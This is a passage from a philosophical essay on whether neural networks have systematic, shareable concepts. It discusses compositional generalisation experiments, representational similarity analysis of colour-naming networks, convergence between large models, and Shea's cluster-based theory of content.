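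Aydede objects to both sides. For him, a system has a language of thought if its representations have a combinatorial structure and its processes are sensitive to that structure, however the hardware achieves this. By that definition, a network that met van Gelder's conditions would be a new and interesting kind of Classical system rather than an alternative to one. Part of the dispute is then about what to call such a network. The rest is about the third and fourth steps of the original argument, which concern how similar a constituent has to be from one thought to the next and what would make a network reuse it.

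### Training a network to be systematic

By 1994, connectionists had proposed many models to answer the challenge. *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) says that it was generally unclear whether any of them succeeded. One difficulty was defining what counted as success. That year, Robert Hadley proposed a strict test based on how people learn language, in which the network has to handle a word in a grammatical position where it never appeared in training.

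Suppose a network must name either the first or the second member of any ordered pair drawn from ten names, which gives 100 pairs and 200 questions. In the strict test, we would show it "John" only in first place during training and then ask about pairs with "John" in second place. A network with separate input units for the two places would fail, for the same reason that Hinton's family tree network would fail on a new person.

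Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni found a similar failure in 2018. They trained recurrent networks to turn commands such as "walk twice" into sequences of actions, but showed them "jump" almost entirely on its own. On new commands that combined "jump" with familiar words, even the best networks got only about 1 per cent right.

In 2023, the same researchers reported much better results in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*. They trained a transformer on many small tasks, each with its own invented words and rules. A task might show that "dax" means a red circle and that "lug fep" means three blue ones, and then test the network on "dax fep". The meanings changed from task to task, so the network could not rely on memorising them and had to work them out from each task's examples and reuse them. On new tasks of this kind it was about as accurate as people,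 at roughly 80 per cent, and made similar mistakes. It still failed when the correct output was longer than any it had produced in training.

Fodor and Pylyshyn could accept all of this, because the systematicity came from the feedback and not from the network's design. An ordinary training signal left gaps, and a special one removed many of them. But a symbol system does not guarantee systematicity either, since a programmer can easily write a rule that applies to John only when he is the one who loves. Fodor and Pylyshyn say that a Classical theory would have to "go out of its way" to allow such gaps. This is a claim about what is natural for a design, and training can also make some gaps unnatural for a network.

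Behaviour alone cannot show how a network is systematic. The lazy and rich networks of Flesch and colleagues answered equally well with very different hidden layers. In *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization* (2025), Florian Redhardt, Yassir Akram and Simon Schug found that larger networks trained on more data learned to handle new combinations of familiar task components, provided the training covered enough of the possible combinations. When a network succeeded, they could read the components from its hidden activity with a linear probe. This suggests that successful networks keep their constituents recoverable, as van Gelder proposed, though a probe does not show that the network uses them.

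David and Fomin's weekday patching experiment comes closer to showing that a model uses its constituents. Gemma-31B's answers followed the patched-in day under both calendars, so the day's identity behaved like a part that the rest of the model could combine with either order. The model's trouble with longer jumps in the new order is weak evidence against constituents, since people who had just learned a new order of the days would probably also have to count through it.

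Transformers complicate the old dispute. They start every occurrence of "John" with the same stored vector, which is close to a Classical constituent, but the context then changes this vector from layer to layer, as Smolensky would expect.

One could test how much of the constituent survives a change of role by taking the vector at "John" from a middle layer in "John loves the girl" and copying it over the vector at "Bill" in "the girl loves Bill". If the model then outputs that the girl loves John, the pattern it formed for John as the lover also works for John as the one who is loved. If its output mixes up who loves whom, the pattern is tied to its role, like Hinton's. The copy should replace the vector in a layer early enough that information from "Bill" has not yet reached the vectors at later words.

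### Whether people have stable concepts

The demand for stable constituents assumes that people have them. Daniel Casasanto and Gary Lupyan deny that they do in *All Concepts Are Ad Hoc Concepts* (2015). In the 1980s, the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou used the term "ad hoc" for categories that people make up for a purpose, such as things to save from a burning house. Casasanto and Lupyan extend it to every concept, including ordinary ones such as "dog". On their view, people construct a concept each time they use it, from what they know and the cues they have at that moment, and no core set of features has to be active every time. They think concepts seem stable because many of these occasions are alike.

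An earlier experiment by Barsalou is among the best evidence for the other side. In 1982, he had people read a sentence and then judge whether something in it had a certain property. They confirmed that a skunk has a smell about equally fast whether or not the sentence had anything to do with smell, but they were quicker to confirm that a basketball floats if the sentence made floating relevant. Some knowledge therefore seems to come to mind with the word, and some only when the context makes it relevant. The philosopher Edouard Machery holds that a concept consists of the first kind, the knowledge that people retrieve by default.

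Neither kind of result settles whether concepts have a stable core. Equal speed in two contexts does not show that the smell comes to mind in every context, and Casasanto and Lupyan could reply that smell is relevant to skunks on nearly every occasion. The variation they emphasise is also what we would expect if concepts had a stable core and a changeable periphery. To refute the existence of a core, they would need to show that each proposed core feature is inactive in at least one context where people still fully understand the word "skunk". The table of coffee features has this structure, since no feature is present in all three contexts.

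Either answer weakens the case against networks. If Casasanto and Lupyan are right, people think systematically without having identical constituents, so the condition in the third step of Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument is stricter than systematic thought requires. If people do have a stable core, the rest of the concept still varies around it, and a network has something similar if its vectors for "coffee" share a component that has the same effects in every context. We therefore can't conclude that a network lacks a concept just because the word's vector changes with context.

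Exchanging the variants would provide stronger evidence. Researchers could take the vector for "coffee" from a sentence about a cup and put it into a sentence about a can. Some of the model's answers should change, such as whether the coffee is hot. But if the model correctly answered whether coffee contains caffeine or comes from a plant with each sentence's own vector, and failed after the exchange, it would be hard to maintain that the two vectors belong to one concept.

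## Colour networks and sameness of concept between networks

Two vectors for "coffee" can be exchanged within one network because both list activity levels over the same units. Two networks, like two people, have no units in common. Yet people apparently share concepts, so anyone who identifies concepts with patterns of activity has to explain when a pattern in one system is the same concept as a different-looking pattern in another.

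### Positions without shared axes

In 1989 the philosopher Paul Churchland proposed that points close together in a network's activation space are similar in meaning. His critics Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore call this view state-space semantics. *How Can I Know What You Think?* (Laakso and Cottrell, 1998) lists several findings in its favour. People largely agree about which things are similar, they recognise a word faster just after a related one, and they find some members of a category more typical than others. We would expect all of this if concepts were positions in a space and people had similar spaces.

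Fodor and Lepore objected in 1992 that closeness makes sense only within a single space. To compare your space with mine, we would need to know that their axes are the same. Churchland's early version gave each axis a meaning, such as wetness, so to find out whether you and I share the concept of water, we would first have to find out whether we share the concept of wetness, which is the same problem. The problem seems worse for networks of different sizes. In a later paper, Fodor and Lepore argue that a space with axes for "wet" and "potable" cannot contain the same concepts as one with a further axis for "H₂O".

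Fodor and Lepore also object to the view's holism. If the meaning of each thought depends on its relations to all the others, then what I mean by "dog" depends on what I mean by "lightbulb", and any difference between us affects every concept. They think this would make communication, language learning and scientific progress impossible.

Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell, of the University of California, San Diego, accept that meaning depends on relations to other points, but argue that comparing two networks doesn't require matching their axes. We can instead measure the distances between points within each network and then correlate the two lists of distances. This is essentially representational similarity analysis (RSA), which neuroscientists introduced under that name ten years later. Adding a unit that stays at 0.5 for every item gives a network another axis but doesn't change any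 of the distances.

### Four codes for the same colours

Laakso and Cottrell tested the idea on networks that learned to name colours. They had measurements of the light from 627 colour samples, each of which was red, yellow, green, blue or purple. The network had one output unit for each of these names. To imitate species with different senses, they encoded the samples in four ways:

| Code | Input units | What the units receive |
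|---|---|---|
| Real | 12 | light intensity at 12 wavelengths, scaled to between 0 and 1 |
| Binary | 96 | the same 12 values, each as an eight-digit binary number |
| Gaussian | 60 | the same 12 values, each as a bump of activity over five units |
| Sequential | 3 | the three digits of the sample's number in the list |

The sequential code contains no measurement of light. It can still predict colour because the samples were listed in order of colour, with 115 reds followed by 120 yellows and so on. But the code is awkward to learn from, because consecutive samples can be far apart. Sample 459, coded as (0.4, 0.5, 0.9), is 0.1 away from sample 458 but 0.91 away from sample 460, which is coded as (0.4, 0.6, 0.0).

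In the first experiment, Laakso and Cottrell trained five networks on each code, all with three hidden units but different starting weights. They then presented all 627 samples again and measured the distance between the hidden vectors for each of the 196,251 pairs of samples. They correlated each network's distances with those of every other network. In the second experiment, they used only the sequential code and a fuller version of the real code with 61 input units, and varied the number of hidden units from 1 to 10. Networks with one or two hidden units failed to learn the task, so the results cover only those with three or more.

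| Hidden layers compared | Correlation of distances |
|---|---|
| Same code, different starting weights | above 0.87 |
| Real, binary and Gaussian codes with one another | above 0.8 |
| Real code, 3 to 10 hidden units | 0.934 on average |
| Sequential code, 3 to 10 hidden units | 0.934 on average |
| Real code with sequential code, second experiment | about 0.3 |

Training, rather than the inputs, created most of the agreement. In the second experiment, the distances in the hidden layer had an average correlation of only 0.23 with those in the real input code and 0.33 with those in the sequential one. The results also address the point about axes, since a network with three hidden units and one with ten had nearly the same pattern of distances.

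The evidence about different senses is weaker. The real and Gaussian inputs already correlated at nearly 1 with each other, and the binary inputs correlated at about 0.6 with both, so these "species" sensed much the same thing. Only the sequential code differed greatly, and networks trained on it matched the others less well in the first experiment and poorly in the second. Laakso and Cottrell attribute the second result to shorter training. In a longer study published in 2000, they used a different measure, based on the rank order of distances. Shea (2003) reports in *Empirical Lessons for Philosophical Theories of Mental Content* that this study found high similarity between all the trained networks with at least three hidden units, whatever their input code.

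### Agreement about five labels

A high correlation may also be weaker evidence of similarity than it appears, because all the networks learned the same five labels. Suppose that in each of two networks, all samples of the same colour lie at a single point. With five equally common colours, about a fifth of all pairs then have a distance of 0. Suppose also that the distances between different colours average 1, with a standard deviation of 0.2, and are unrelated in the two networks. For example, one network might place red near purple and the other might place it near green. The covariance of the two lists of distances is 0.8 − 0.8² = 0.16, and the variance of each is 0.8 × 1.04 − 0.8² = 0.192. Their correlation is therefore 0.83, even though the networks are alike only in which samples they group together.

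The averages of 0.93 suggest that the colour networks agreed about more than this, but how much more depends on how widely the distances between colours varied. It would help to compare only the ten distances between the centres of the five colours. This comparison is the more important one for state-space semantics, which holds that the concept of red depends on where red lies relative to the other colours.

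Fodor and Lepore replied in 1999 that similarity of content makes no sense unless content can also be identical. Nicholas Shea, a philosopher then at King's College London, agrees with the principle but thinks it poses little problem here, because a correlation of exactly 1 would count as identity. Two networks could reach it if they had the same design and starting weights and saw the same samples in the same order. In practice this hardly ever happens. If content depends on the whole arrangement, two people would then almost never have the same concept of red, only similar ones, and we would need a standard for how similar is similar enough. The distance measure does not remove this holism, but it makes it less of a problem, since small differences in the arrangement give only small differences in the score.

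The method also depends on knowing which points to compare. Laakso and Cottrell assume that each point is labelled with the stimulus that produced it. When they compare the distance from sample 12 to sample 300 in two networks, they already know, from information outside the activation spaces, that both networks received these samples. The original objection was about what makes two concepts the same, and the labels supply part of the answer.

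### Convergence between large models

In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, a much broader claim about modern models. They argue that as models improve, their representations become more alike, even if one model learned from images and another from text. They attribute this to the data all coming from the same world, which good models end up representing in similar ways. Comparing representations of images and text also requires labels, because researchers have to pair each picture with its caption to know which points correspond.

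Testing whether larger models agree more is difficult because some similarity scores rise with size for statistical reasons. If two networks give each of n items a random vector of p numbers, the standard version of linear CKA, one such score, is roughly p/(p + n). Random vectors in a large space are all about equally far apart, so the two networks' tables of similarities between items look much the same. For 100 items, the score is about 0.5 if the vectors have 100 entries, 0.91 if they have 1,000 and 0.98 if they have 4,000. Someone who used this score to compare networks of increasing width could therefore wrongly conclude that they were converging.

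Hu and colleagues, whose study of displacements in 23 language models came up earlier, use a version of CKA that corrects for this. They also calibrate their scores with a procedure they take from work by Gröger and colleagues (2026). After computing the score for two models, they shuffle the items in one of them, so that "dog" in the first model may line up with "law" in the second, and compute it again. They do this 200 times and set a threshold γ that only a small, chosen share of the scores exceeds. If ρ is the original score and ρ_max the highest possible one, the calibrated score is

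ρ_cal = max(0, ρ − γ) / (ρ_max − γ).

If the maximum is 1, a raw score of 0.95 becomes 0.90 when the threshold is 0.5, but only 0.44 when the threshold is 0.91. A raw score below the threshold becomes zero.

Hu and colleagues' results support part of the convergence claim, since the more capable models were also more similar to the largest Qwen model in how context changes the representations of words. This similarity was less closely related to size. Its correlation with the number of weights was only 0.31, which could easily be chance, although a second measure did show a link with size. The match in the word representations themselves fell sharply when the contexts were scrambled, so it was not just a property of the isolated words. Hu and colleagues can't rule out that the more capable models also had better training data. The models probably also learned from much of the same internet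 text, so their agreement may reflect that text as much as the world.

Calibration removes chance agreement, but not agreement with other causes. The colour networks that shared only their five labels would pass the shuffling test easily. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues warn that RSA can similarly lead researchers to wrong conclusions about mechanisms when they compare complex systems. Suppose every round object in a set of pictures is red and every square one is blue. A network that responds only to shape and a network that responds only to colour could then have identical distances between the pictures. Researchers would need to include a picture such as a blue ball to see the difference.

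Researchers don't agree on a standard measure of similarity between networks. The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics* describes the literature as "hopelessly replete" with competing methods and says it is still unclear what it means for two neural systems to be alike. A claim that two models have converged therefore has to specify the items, the layer and the measure.

### Swapping the English and the Italians

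Even a perfect match between two geometries might not tell us what either represents. In Hinton's family trees, for example, we can replace every name with its counterpart in the other family, such as Colin with Alfonso and James with Marco. The English and Italian facts change places, but the list of 104 facts is otherwise the same, so the pattern of relations doesn't distinguish Colin from Alfonso.

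There is a less obvious swap within each family. We can exchange the two sides of the tree, replacing each man by the woman in the matching position and each woman by the matching man, and also exchange "father" with "mother", "uncle" with "aunt" and so on for the other relations. Every fact again becomes a fact:

| Original fact | Families swapped | Sexes and relations swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Colin's father is James | Alfonso's father is Marco | Charlotte's mother is Victoria |
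| Arthur's wife is Margaret | Emilio's wife is Gina | Jennifer's husband is Charles |
| Victoria's brother is Arthur | Lucia's brother is Emilio | James's sister is Jennifer |

So the structure doesn't determine who is male, or whether a relation is fatherhood or motherhood.

The same is true of a network that has learned all the facts. If we swap the weights leading out of Colin's input unit with those leading out of Alfonso's, do the same for the other eleven pairs, and swap the weights into their output units to match, the new network answers every question as well as the old one. If its geometry were perfectly symmetrical, the table of distances would not change either, and RSA would give a score of 1. In a real network, the random starting weights would create small differences between the two halves, but these would not show which half is English. Hinton can describe a unit by the people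 who activate it only because he knows whom each input unit stands for.

Such swaps are possible only because Hinton made the trees so regular. If Colin had a second sister, the English family would no longer match the Italian one, and real languages contain few exact symmetries of this kind. A sufficiently irregular structure allows only one way of assigning its own names to its own positions, but it may still fit a different subject. A register of companies could have the same pattern of links as a family tree, with "owned by" in place of "child of". We could not tell from the structure alone whether it described relatives or businesses.

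Elman makes a similar admission that his word prediction network has no access to the content of its noun categories, because no information connects them to the real world. He proposes having a network learn the structure in what people say and, at the same time, the structure in the surroundings in which they say it. The meaning of a word would then develop from the associations between the two.

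### Causes outside the network

Churchland's later version of state-space semantics, from 1998, includes a similar connection. A point gets its content partly from its position relative to other meaningful points and partly from its causal relations to stable features of the environment. The causal relations break the symmetry, because if Colin's face activates one pattern and Alfonso's another, the patterns have different causes even if their places in the geometry match.

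Hinton's network has no such connection to faces. An input unit stands for Colin because the experimenter who switches it on has decided that it does. If Colin were a real person, he could influence the network only through people who knew about him. Likewise, the output refers to James because someone reads it that way.

Causal connections raise their own problem, because many things may regularly occur along with the one we have in mind. Shea repeats a well-known story about a network that learned to pick out photographs containing camouflaged tanks but failed completely on new photographs. All the pictures with tanks had been taken in the morning and all the others in the afternoon, and the network had learned to detect the difference in light. The researchers apparently never published the case, so it is better as an illustration than as evidence. During training, the network's "tank"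 output went along with tanks and with morning light equally well, so we can't determine from causal covariation in the training set which of the two it represented.

### Shea's clusters

Shea uses success on new examples to decide what a network represents. He first asks which internal states have content. Assuming that each hidden unit represents its own feature produces long, peculiar lists of features that differ between networks. He proposes that content is carried by clusters, which are groups of points that lie close together in a hidden layer. Points in the same cluster have similar effects on the next layer whatever the weights are, and networks with different numbers of units can have the same clusters.

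Shea argues that clusters have content because we need that content to explain how a network can classify new inputs correctly. Suppose the colour network correctly names a new red sample. The sample's input pattern differs from every pattern in training, so the network cannot be repeating a stored answer. It succeeds because the new sample shares a property with earlier red samples and therefore falls into the same hidden cluster. If that property is also relevant to the task, he takes the cluster to represent it.

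Activity in a cluster represents that the current sample has a particular property. This property is common to the training samples in the cluster, distinguishes them from the samples in other clusters, and is causally or constitutively relevant to what the outputs represent. It need not have its own output unit. For example, NETtalk, a 1987 network that learned to pronounce English text, represented each speech sound as a pattern over output units for features such as voicing. Its hidden vectors fell into two broad groups, one for vowels and one for consonants.

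This account allows for mistakes. If an orange sample falls into the red cluster, the hidden layer wrongly represents it as red. The account also gives a sensible result for the tank network, which did not succeed with new photographs. There was no success for tanks to explain, so we have no reason to say that the network's clusters represented tanks.

Shea regards the correlation used by Laakso and Cottrell as sufficient but not necessary for concluding that two networks trained on the same task have the same contents. Suppose the red cluster is 1 unit from yellow and 3 from blue in one network, but 3 from yellow and 1 from blue in another, and yellow and blue are 2 apart in both. The rank correlation between the two sets of distances is −1, but both networks represent the same three colours if the same samples fall into the same clusters. Distances help to identify the clusters but are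 not part of what the clusters mean, so Shea avoids most of the holism that troubled Fodor and Lepore. A little holism remains because what distinguishes the samples in one cluster depends on what is in the others.

To rule out contents like "red or blue or green or yellow", Shea allows only properties that could feature in natural laws, and he leaves it to other philosophers to say which these are. What the hidden layer represents also depends on what the outputs represent, which comes from the network's human trainer. He suggests that in animals, evolution could provide the purposes that the trainer provides here. He developed the cluster account in a 2007 article. In a 2018 book, he applied the wider idea to biological systems, basing content on relations to the world that explain how a system succeeds at tasks for which evolution or learning has shaped it.

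Whether clusters or whole geometries explain more about a network's behaviour is partly an empirical question. Townsend (2023) extended Laakso and Cottrell's method to test Shea's cluster-based account against the structural accounts of Churchland and others.

### A network trained only on text

The colour network with the sequential code received no information about light. It could learn which samples were red only because someone had sorted the list by colour. This makes it a useful model for a language model trained only on text, which receives words without the things they describe, in an order that people chose partly because of what those things are like.

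On a purely structural view, both networks have concepts to the extent that their geometry matches that of systems that can see. On this view, the sequential network had a poor concept of red, at least in the second experiment, and a language model could have a good one. If Huh and colleagues are right that models of text and images converge, this would count strongly in favour of language models. But someone would still have to pair words with pictures to make the match, and the problem of the two families would still arise.

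On a causal view, whether a network trained only on text refers to things in the world depends on which causes count. If a system needs its own contact with things, as Elman's proposal suggests, the network does not refer to them until someone connects it to a camera or some other source. That condition seems too strict for people, who can talk about Aristotle without having met him. Their use of the name goes back to him through a chain of other speakers. If such chains are enough, the word "red" in the network's training text is also connected to red things, through the people who wrote the text.

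Shea did not discuss language models in 2003, but his rule can be applied to them. The training task fixes what the outputs represent, which here is the next word. A hidden cluster can then represent whatever property explains why the model predicts the next word correctly in new sentences. By this rule, the cluster for human nouns in Elman's network represents only a class of words. The network's sentences were made from templates and word lists and did not describe real events, so "cookie" followed "eat" only because both words were on the right lists.

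Text written by people is different, because facts about the world affect which word comes next. People write "Rome" after "The Colosseum is in" because the Colosseum is there. If a model predicts such words correctly in sentences it has not seen, partly because a cluster groups Roman landmarks together, then by Shea's rule there is a case for saying that the cluster represents a fact about where they are. One could reply that the location matters only because it affects what people write, and that the model is tracking their writing habits. To separate the two, we would need cases in which writers are commonly wrong, and we would check whether the model succeeds by matching the facts or by matching what people write. But success here means predicting the text, so a model that repeated a common mistake would be doing its task well.

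The three views differ most clearly over two networks that are identical inside. Suppose one network is trained on real family records, and another on identical records that a program happened to generate without any information about those families. If they start with the same weights, training gives them the same final weights and geometry. On a structural view, they have the same concepts. On a causal view that accepts chains of testimony, only the first network refers to real people. The same is true on Shea's account, which makes content depend partly on how a network developed. If the records contain enough regularities, the first network could correctly answer new questions about the families, and facts about those families would explain why. If the second network gave the same answers, it would be right about them only by coincidence.
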